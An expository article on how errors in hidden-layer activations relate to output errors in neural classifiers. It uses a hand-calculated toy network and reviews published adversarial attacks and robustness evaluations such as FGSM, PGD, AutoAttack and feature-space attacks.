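# How errors in hidden-layer activations relate to errors in the output of neural classifiers

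## What activation errors and output errors are

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort e-mails into spam and non-spam, or photographs by the kind of object they show. The input is a list of numbers, and each stage of the program computes a new list from the previous one. The last list holds one score for each class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The lists between the input and the scores are the hidden layers, and the numbers in them are the activations.

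A disturbance in a classifier's input changes the hidden-layer activations first and the output scores afterwards. The disturbance may be ordinary camera noise or an adversarial change, a slight alteration made deliberately to cause a misclassification. The change in the activations is the activation error, and the resulting change in the scores is the output error. The output error depends on what the remaining layers do, so the size of the activation error is not a reliable guide to the size of the output error.

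### From the input to the scores

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, or unit. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as a function that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and sends the total through an activation function. A layer is a group of neurons that all read the same incoming list, each with weights of its own. With the weights in a matrix W, one row per neuron, and the biases in a vector b, a whole layer fits on one line:

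new activations = σ(W · old activations + b)

Here σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The classifier is a composition of such layers, where each layer after the first takes the output of the one before it. In the plain design, these later layers have no other access to the classifier's input.

A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a chain of linear steps is itself a single linear step. The last layer has no activation function, so its scores can be negative.

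In a real network, a training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the network on labelled examples, measures the mismatch between outputs and labels as a single number, called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It gets that direction from the gradient, which lists how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight.

The scores of the last layer are called logits. A classifier converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that softmax preserves the order of the logits, so anyone who wants only the top class can skip it and pick the largest logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

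The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls this the class or logit margin and distinguishes it from the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. The logit margin takes one subtraction to compute, but finding the input margin requires searching the neighbourhood of the input, which is much harder.

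### A network small enough for hand calculation

Nobody can follow an error by eye through a network with millions of weights. The one below has eight. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, two classes (0 and 1) and no biases. The rows of its first weight matrix, W1, are (2, −2) and (1, 1), so the first hidden unit responds to the difference between the inputs and the second to their sum. The rows of the second matrix, W2, are (−3, 1) and (3, 0). For the input (0.55, 0.50), whose correct class is 0, the calculation runs:

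```
hidden unit 1:    max(0, 2·0.55 − 2·0.50)  =  0.10
hidden unit 2:    max(0, 0.55 + 0.50)      =  1.05

logit of class 0:   −3·0.10 + 1·1.05       =  0.75
logit of class 1:    3·0.10 + 0·1.05       =  0.30
```

The network correctly predicts class 0, whose logit is 0.45 higher than the other. Softmax turns the two logits into probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.39. These activations and logits, which the network computes for the undisturbed input, make up the clean run. The first hidden unit has an activation of only 0.10, compared with 1.05 for the second, but it has larger weights into both logits.

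### Two senses of activation error

The activation error at layer l is the difference f_l(x′) − f_l(x), where f_l(x) is the layer's activations on an input x and x′ is a disturbed version of x. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls this difference the "activation shift". The activations on x are the reference even if the network misclassifies x, so measuring the error doesn't require knowing what the activations ought to be.

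The other sense of the term requires a correct value, which most hidden units don't have because training only penalizes errors in the final scores. The exception is a network whose hidden units are trained to match labelled concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which one layer has a unit for each concept, such as wing colour or beak shape in photographs of birds. A high value on the unit for black wings is then wrong if the bird is white, even when nothing has disturbed the network.

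A weaker definition of activation error relies on concept labels that researchers attach to hidden neurons after training. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) counted how often each labeled neuron became active on images without its concept. The neuron labeled "central reservation" rose above 40 percent of its maximum activation on about 20 percent of such images. It is hard to tell whether the neuron or the label is at fault. Dalal and colleagues expect a network to spread information over groups of neurons, in which case no single label could fit perfectly.

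A disturbance can create an activation error in the first sense while removing one in the second. This happens when the clean run represents a concept incorrectly and the disturbance corrects it. Unless qualified, "activation error" means the difference from the clean run.

### When the scores move and when the answer changes

The output error is the change in the logits that a disturbance causes. It causes a misclassification when it makes a wrong class score highest. The output error can be any size, but misclassification is all-or-nothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference mathematically. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. An input can therefore move up to that boundary without changing the predicted class.

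An output error causes a misclassification only if it closes the margin, which is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. In the example the margin is 0.45, so class 0 keeps its lead as long as each logit changes by less than 0.225. The smallest output error that could close the margin has a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.45/√2, or about 0.32, and it lowers class 0's logit and raises class 1's by equal amounts. Raising both logits by 5 would be a far larger output error, but it would change neither the predicted class nor the probabilities.

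Robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues describe as the standard metric in the literature, counts the test inputs that a classifier gets right both undisturbed and under every disturbance up to a stated size. Testers usually cannot check every disturbance, so for a classifier without a proven guarantee, the figure refers only to particular attacks. An output error affects robust accuracy only if it changes the predicted class. Brau and colleagues also warn that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an input and stay wrong throughout its neighbourhood, so a stable prediction is not necessarily correct. Likewise, hidden-layer activations that stay close to their values in the clean run are not evidence that the clean run classified the input correctly.

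### Two measures, and why they can disagree

An activation error is a list with one entry per unit. To compare errors, researchers reduce this list to a single number in different ways.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, built a filter that cleans up images before the classifier sees them, and they wanted to know how much of the disturbance was left at each layer. They divided the size of the error by the size of the clean activations:

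E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

This is the relative activation error. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the overall size of a list. Liao and colleagues used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. The intrusion-detection paper uses the same ratio with the L2 norm, the Euclidean length.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, who try to detect adversarial inputs from the way their errors grow inside the network, used a different number. They squared the Euclidean length of the error and divided by D_l, the number of units in the layer:

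d_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖² / D_l

Dividing by D_l, the number of units in layer l, corrects for width, because the sum has one square per unit. Yun and colleagues count the input as layer 0 and the logits as the last layer, so one series of numbers describes a disturbance from input to output.

For a single input and a single layer of one network, the choice between relative error and squared distance per unit hardly matters. The clean activations and the number of units are constant, so both measures rank any set of disturbances in the same order if they use the same norm. Across layers, the two measures can disagree. Suppose two successive layers have 100 units each. In the first, the clean activations have length 10 and the error has length 1. In the second, the lengths are 40 and 2. The relative error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, while the squared distance per unit rises from 0.01 to 0.04.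 One paper could correctly report that the error halves between these layers, and another that it quadruples.

Absolute hidden errors are even harder to compare between networks, because two networks can compute the same function with hidden activations of different sizes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a single ReLU unit, where multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. If W1 in the example network is made ten times larger and W2 ten times smaller, the hidden activations for the same input become (1.0, 10.5), but the logits are still 0.75 and 0.30. Any disturbance of the input now causes a hidden error ten times as long, so the squared distance per unit goes up by a factor of 100, while the relative error and the network's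 output for every input stay the same.

Rescaling can also change the relative error. If only the first hidden unit is scaled up by ten, the clean activations become (1.0, 1.05). An error of 0.1 confined to that unit, which was about 9 percent of the clean length, becomes an error of 1.0, or about 69 percent. The network still computes the same function. This matters most for claims about training, because training changes the weights. A drop in either the absolute or the relative error may mean that the network has become steadier, or only that its hidden units now run on a different scale. This kind of rescaling does not change the logits, so there is good reason to distrust any report of smaller activation errors that leaves out the output error.

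Relative errors from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may use different norms. An error of 1 in a single unit and an error of 0.01 in each of 100 units have the same L1 norm, but their Euclidean norms are 1 and 0.1. Relative error can also become very large when the ReLU has set nearly a whole layer to zero, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Where a disturbance enters

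A disturbance can enter a network through its input, or it can alter the activations or weights directly. According to *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), many researchers have studied adversarial and random corruption of inputs, but few have studied random noise in the weights.

Hardware faults are the more common of the other two cases. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) selects each weight or activation with a fixed probability and corrupts one bit of every selected number, with separate trials for weights and activations. The harm depends strongly on which bit is flipped, because flipping the lowest bit barely changes a number, while flipping the sign bit reverses its sign. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) corrupts weights before the run starts, because they are fixed, but has to corrupt neurons' outputs during the run, because they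 depend on the input.

A fault in a layer's weights can be treated as a direct disturbance to the sums that enter its units. If the fault changes the weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, a layer that receives activations h computes Wh + ΔW·h instead of Wh. The size of the extra term depends on h, so the same faulty weight can matter for one input and be harmless for another. *Deep lifts* (2026) defines a disturbance as a bounded perturbation at every layer, which may depend on the current activations, and proves that stability against such disturbances implies a form of stability against changes to the weights.

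Whether an activation error reaches the output depends on the later layers, regardless of where the disturbance entered. In the example network, the weight from the second hidden unit to class 1 is zero, so an error of any size in that unit leaves the logit of class 1 unchanged. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), which deals with networks of labelled concepts, starts from the reasonable default expectation that an error in the concept layer will most likely harm the prediction as well.

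The other question is whether training can reduce the output error, either by keeping the activation error small or by making the later layers less sensitive to it. Training could instead widen the margin, which would leave the output error just as large but keep it from changing the predicted class.

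## How adversarial inputs are built from the classifier's output

Most attackers construct adversarial inputs by calculating how changes to an input affect the classifier's logits, then changing the input in the direction that most increases the output error. Some target the activations of a hidden layer instead, using similar methods.

Petersen and Zech call x′ an adversarial example for an input x if it meets three conditions. x′ must lie within a stated distance of x, both must have the same true class, and the classifier must classify x correctly and x′ incorrectly. An attack program can't check the second condition, because nobody has labelled x′. Researchers therefore keep the distance small enough that a person would presumably give both inputs the same label.

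If ε is the largest distance allowed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with x′ a valid input

Here y is the correct class and L is a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. An attack uses gradients to change the input so that the loss rises, whereas training uses them to lower the loss by changing the weights. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. Most of the attacks below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can therefore compute these gradients.

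### What a perturbation budget allows

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files normally store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get inputs between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 levels. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

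Both kinds appear in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which tests defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, over three times the L2 budget. But an attacker can shift one colour value by half its range within the L2 budget, which would exceed the L∞ budget. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

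### The first optimisation attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set the problem up the other way round. They picked a wrong class t and tried to find the shortest change r that reaches it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = t, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, which makes the first constraint awkward for an optimiser. They replaced it with a loss that is low when the network favours class t:

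minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t)

The constant c sets the penalty on long changes. The method uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and searches over c for a solution that the classifier assigns to class t. Because a neural network's loss can have many local minima, the resulting change is short but not necessarily the shortest.

The method worked on every sample tested. One network had two hidden layers of 100 units and correctly classified all its training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 5 percent of the images, so the direction of a change evidently matters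 much more than its size.

Changes computed to fool one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of the MNIST training set, computed changes against a network trained on one half, and enlarged them to an average of 0.1 per pixel. Networks trained on the other half misclassified 22 to 50 percent of the changed test images, compared with under 3 percent for random noise of the same size. So an attacker who lacks a network's weights can compute changes against a substitute network, and those changes may also fool the target.

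### Choosing a few pixels from the Jacobian

The L-BFGS attack requires a fresh optimisation for every value of c, and it gives the attacker no control over how many pixels change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, addressed both problems with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of input and output. The entry ∂F_j/∂x_i is the rate at which the probability F_j of class j changes as input i increases. For a chosen wrong class t, every input gets a score:

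S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

The score is zero if ∂F_t/∂x_i is negative or the sum is positive. A high score means that increasing input i raises the probability of class t and lowers the combined probability of the other classes. The attack changes the highest-scoring input by a fixed amount and recomputes the Jacobian, repeating these steps until the network predicts class t or the number of changed inputs reaches a limit.

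Very few single pixels pass both tests, so in practice Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one test, but their summed derivatives, 4.5 and −5.9, pass both.

The attack was tested on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) The attack reached the chosen wrong class 97.10 percent of the time and altered 4.02 percent of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Each attack took less than a second. The altered pixels change a great deal, however. The version that brightens pixels sets each one it alters to full intensity, which a small L∞ limit would not allow.

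### One step along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues is slightly older than the Jacobian-based attack. It removes nearly all the computation in the L-BFGS attack by calculating one gradient and taking one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient g with +1, −1 or 0. It is used because a small change r raises the loss by about Σ gᵢrᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, each rᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every rᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The loss then increases by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

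This reasoning is exact for a linear classifier whose output is the sign of a score w·x. Petersen and Zech show that changing each input by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, changes the score to −w·x. The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, which can be so large for a large image that a tiny change to each pixel is enough to change the output.

The example network is linear in this sense wherever its first hidden unit is active. The margin there is −11x₁ + 13x₂, so its gradient is (−11, 13). Raising the loss means lowering the margin, and FGSM does that by increasing the first input and decreasing the second. With ε = 0.05 the attack adds (0.05, −0.05):

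```
attacked input:    (0.60, 0.45)

hidden unit 1:     2·0.60 − 2·0.45    =   0.30
hidden unit 2:     0.60 + 0.45        =   1.05

logit of class 0:  −3·0.30 + 1.05     =   0.15
logit of class 1:   3·0.30            =   0.90
margin:             0.15 − 0.90       =  −0.75
```

The margin falls by 0.05 · (11 + 13) = 1.2, from 0.45 to −0.75, and the network now predicts class 1. Any ε above 0.45/24, or about 0.019, would have changed the prediction. But adding 0.05 to both inputs raises the margin to 0.55, and subtracting 0.05 from both lowers it only to 0.35, so neither of these changes alters the prediction.

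### Repeating the step and projecting back

FGSM depends on the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient of a ReLU network changes whenever a unit switches on or off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. For an L∞ budget the update is:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For L∞, P clips each number to within ε of its original value. For L2, the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its signs, and P shortens the total change to length ε if it is longer. In 2020, Croce and Hein called this method the most popular white-box attack and credited it to Kurakin, Madry and their colleagues.

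On the example input with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02, three steps lead to (0.61, 0.44), and the projection moves this point back to (0.60, 0.45). FGSM gives the same point because the network is linear along the whole path.

Gradient steps can fail for other inputs, such as (0.48, 0.52) with ε = 0.08, where the correct class is again 0. The first hidden unit is off, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ = 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 1). FGSM lowers both inputs and reduces the margin to 0.84. PGD from the same starting point ends up in the same place, however many steps it takes. But (0.56, 0.44) is also within the budget, and there the first hidden unit is on, the margin is −0.44 and the network is wrong. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this, because an inactive ReLU unit contributes nothing to it.

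A common remedy is to start PGD from a random point within the budget. About 28 percent of random starts switch the first hidden unit on, and from there the steps lead to the misclassification. With five random starts, PGD would still miss the misclassification about one time in five.

### Masked gradients and the Carlini-Wagner loss

The choice of loss can also defeat an attack. Writing z for the logits and p for the softmax probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

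∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. A computer may round the whole gradient to zero, and the attack then makes no progress. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network is easy to fool but its gradients don't help find the inputs that fool it.

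Multiplying W2 by 1,000 produces this effect in the example network. The predicted class stays the same for every input, but the logits for (0.55, 0.50) become 750 and 300. The probability of class 1 is then about e^−450, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM on the cross-entropy loss adds nothing to the input. A tester who relied on FGSM would record the network as robust at this point, although changing each input value by 0.019 still flips the predicted class.

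Carlini and Wagner's loss from 2017 avoids the softmax altogether:

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the rescaled network its gradient is (11,000, −13,000), which has the right signs, and FGSM works again. The values still depend on the scale of the logits, though, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the sign-reversed margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so any rescaling cancels out. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be applied to the example network.

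### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack may fail on an input because the classifier is robust there or because the attack is weak. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make that bound far too high.

An attack with too few steps can stop before it reaches a misclassification, but adding steps does not reliably fix this. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks at set iterations whether to halve it. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

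In a comparison of 43 defended models, the loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84 percent, and Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.00 percent. Fixed-step PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered it to 50.42 percent, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53 percent.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new defence:

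- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so a poor choice of loss doesn't affect it in the same way.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the classifier's scores and uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

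An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The results for four CIFAR-10 defences, by Madry, Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues, illustrate why mixing attacks helps. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly under attack with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally published |
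|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The DLR attack and FAB each break Pang's model on every image, while the cross-entropy attack almost never succeeds against it. Atzmon's model has such large logits that nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant, ordinary PGD began to work. FAB has no effect on Xiao's model, where the random search is the strongest single attack.

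AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 re-tested models without random components. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One MNIST defence fell from a published robust accuracy of 64.25 percent to zero. Madry's model, which uses adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), lost only 3 points. The remaining model, which its developers had tested using PGD with 180 restarts, scored 0.03 points above its published figure. Nine defences that add randomness to the classifier also scored lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

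These figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy. One of the models, an MNIST classifier by Zhang and colleagues, also has a mathematically guaranteed lower limit of 93.32 percent. AutoAttack measured 93.96 percent, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.64 percentage points.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion for models without such a guarantee. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a mixture from a pool of attacks, adding whichever one gains the most per step of computation. They tested it on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking, in its January 2022 state, and it beat the best known attack result for 29. On the CIFAR-10 defences with an L∞ budget, the improvements over AutoAttack were typically less than 0.1 points. This is good evidence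 that AutoAttack was close to the limit of the gradient attacks then available, though a new kind of attack could still lower the defences' measured accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

### How close the nearest misclassification is

All of this evidence comes from trained networks, so it doesn't show whether training creates the weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks can have this weakness before any training. For a fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in size and a network with randomly drawn weights, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95.

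The bound on the step doesn't grow with the number of entries d in the input, but the length ‖x‖ of a typical input grows roughly as √d. The required change is therefore on the order of ‖x‖/√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the change is about 1/388 of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. Daniely and Mehalel argue that this is essentially the shortest distance possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

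The proof sketch uses three facts that hold with high probability: the output's absolute value is at most some constant a, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output must change sign. Showing that one straight step also works takes a more technical argument.

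The theorem covers networks with two classes, a constant number of layers and a very large number of positions in the input. The number of channels (values per position) must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU. The restriction to random weights is more serious, because training could in principle make the output either more or less stable. An untrained network also hasn't learned to classify correctly, so the theorem describes how easily its output flips rather than how much accuracy it loses.

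## How adversarial inputs are built to change a hidden layer

An attacker who has the network's weights can also target a hidden layer by choosing an activation error and then searching for an input that produces it. The search still follows gradients, but the loss measures activations and need not involve a class. These attacks directly test how activation errors relate to output errors, because the attacker sets the activation error and an observer can check whether an output error follows.

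### Copying the activations of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from two images of different classes, a source x and a guide x_g. Their attack keeps the image close to the source while it moves the activations at one layer l towards the guide's:

minimise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that enforces limits on each pixel. A maximum change of 10/255 was enough for most layers, though they allowed larger changes for layers close to the input.

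If the activations at layer l matched the guide's exactly, a plain network would produce the guide's logits too, because the later layers have no other input. In practice the match is only partial. The main test network was CaffeNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Sabour and colleagues attacked its last hidden layer, FC7, using 100 random pairs of images and limiting pixel changes to 10/255. After the attack, CaffeNet never gave the source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95 percent of cases. On several other networks, the guide's class was given in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

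The attack came much closer to the guide at FC7 than at early layers. With the same budget, the distance between the activations and the guide's fell on average to 12 percent of its original value at FC7, but only to 66 percent at the second convolutional layer. Even a budget of 25/255 left 45 percent there. Training doesn't seem to be what makes FC7 so easy to steer, since a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights also ended up at 12 percent. (With ordinary random weights it was 26 percent.)

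The linear reasoning behind FGSM explains these results less well. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, solved the same problem and fed the resulting image to the real network. The distance to the guide never fell below 80 percent.

They also compared their images with ones built by Szegedy's method, which aims at a wrong class. For each kind of attack they took the units active for either the source or the attacked image, and counted the percentage active for both:

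| Layer | Attack on activations | Attack on the class |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78 | 94 |
| Third convolutional layer | 60 | 85 |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33 | 70 |
| FC7 | 12 | 39 |

Both attacks produce wrong answers, but the attack that targets the class preserves far more of the original pattern of active units. Misclassification evidently doesn't require replacing nearly all of the original activations.

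The reverse problem, an attack that moves the activations towards another class without changing the answer, is easy to reproduce in the small example network. Take the input (0.55, 0.50) again, with its activations of (0.10, 1.05) and a budget of 0.05. Two possible guides both belong to class 1, and their activations both lie about 0.7 from the source's:

```
guide:                            (0.70, 0.30)    (0.95, 0.75)
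activations of the guide:         (0.80, 1.00)    (0.40, 1.70)

closest input within the budget:  (0.60, 0.45)    (0.60, 0.54)
activations of that input:        (0.30, 1.05)    (0.12, 1.14)
margin of that input:                −0.75            0.42
```

The first guide leads to a misclassification, while the second barely changes the margin. The margin is −6h₁ + h₂, so the first hidden unit affects it six times as much as the second, but Euclidean distance weights the two equally. The easiest way to approach the second guide is to raise the second unit, which favors the correct class.

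Something similar may explain one of the failures that Sabour and colleagues report. After further training on photographs sorted by style, CaffeNet was still easy to attack through its logits, but attacks on FC7 often stalled far from the guide. They suspect that the extra training had distorted FC7 so much that Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful measure. The attack was also unreliable on small images and handwritten digits, where the budget sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

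### A cheaper iterative version

L-BFGS is slow. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced it with plain gradient steps. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis, and each step uses the gradient

η = ∇ₓ ½‖t − f_l(x)‖²

where t is the list of activations to imitate. The program divides η by its largest absolute entry, so that the most affected pixel value changes by one level out of 255. It subtracts the result from the image, clips the values to the valid range and repeats. It stops when the classifier gives the chosen class, or when the activations come within a set distance of t. After 500 steps it gives up. There is no limit on the total change, so its success rates are not comparable with those for a fixed budget.

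The target t can be an average over several images. Rozsa and colleagues tested this on VGG Face, a network that recognises 2,622 people, by averaging the FC7 activations of up to 50 photographs of each person. They then altered pictures of twelve faces to try to make the network identify each one as every other person in the collection. About 98.3 percent of the attempts fooled the classifier. Attacks on the softmax output succeeded at a similar rate, about 98.4 percent, but the attacks on FC7 made less visible changes for ten of the twelve faces.

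Many face recognition systems drop the last layer and compare FC7 activations with a stored average. Rozsa and colleagues set the acceptance threshold so that one stranger in 1,000 would pass by chance, and LOTS reached every target with even less visible changes. These systems are the limiting case of the relation between activation error and output error, because their decision depends only on how far the activations are from the stored average, and no later layer can absorb or redirect the activation error.

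On the full classifier, the 41 to 45 failures per face involved roughly the same target people. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that the network already has trouble recognising these people.

### Wrong answers that miss the chosen class

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use the same kind of loss, the Euclidean distance to a target image's activations at one layer. Their Activation Attack takes ten steps along the sign of an accumulated gradient and changes each pixel by at most 0.07 in total, or about 18 levels out of 255. For each source image, they pick a wrong class at random. The target is the image, from a small library of that class, whose activations are furthest from the source's.

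On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attack caused an error on nearly every image and produced the chosen class more than 99 percent of the time. In a white-box test on DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, Inkawhich and colleagues measured an error rate of 98.1 percent, but the network assigned only 20.08 percent of the attacked images to the chosen class.

An attack on the output with the same pixel budget reached the chosen class in 99.99 percent of cases, so the budget was not what limited the hidden-layer attack. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the hidden-layer attack moves toward one example of the chosen class and doesn't get close enough to it in ten steps. With 1,000 classes, there are also many more boundaries between the source and the target than with ten. Any of the other 999 classes counts as an error, so an activation error can be large enough to cause a misclassification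 but be in the wrong direction to reach the chosen class.

Sabour and colleagues had a much higher hit rate on ImageNet with a smaller budget, but they attacked the last hidden layer and used a slower, more thorough optimiser. The DenseNet attack targeted layer 7, on a scale where layer 22 gives the logits, so far more computation followed that could change the effect of a partial match. Inkawhich and colleagues chose layer 7 because it worked best against a second network, which is a different goal from making the first network predict a chosen class.

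### Scrambling the activations without a target

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, dispense with the guide image as well as the label. Their Feature Disruptive Attack begins with the clean activations at each layer. At every position in the image, it takes the mean over the channels and treats activations above that mean as support for the current answer. The attack then weakens those activations and strengthens the others:

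maximise Σ_l ( log‖activations that began below the mean‖₂ − log‖activations that began above it‖₂ )

The sum runs over the network's nonlinear layers, and the pixel change must stay within an L∞ bound. Ganeshan and colleagues treat a high activation as support for the predicted class. They acknowledge that this is not always true, but found the approximation good enough to use.

They measured activation error with cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Their attack, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, produced a distance of 0.81 just before the logits in ResNet-152. PGD produced 0.49 with cross-entropy and 0.37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

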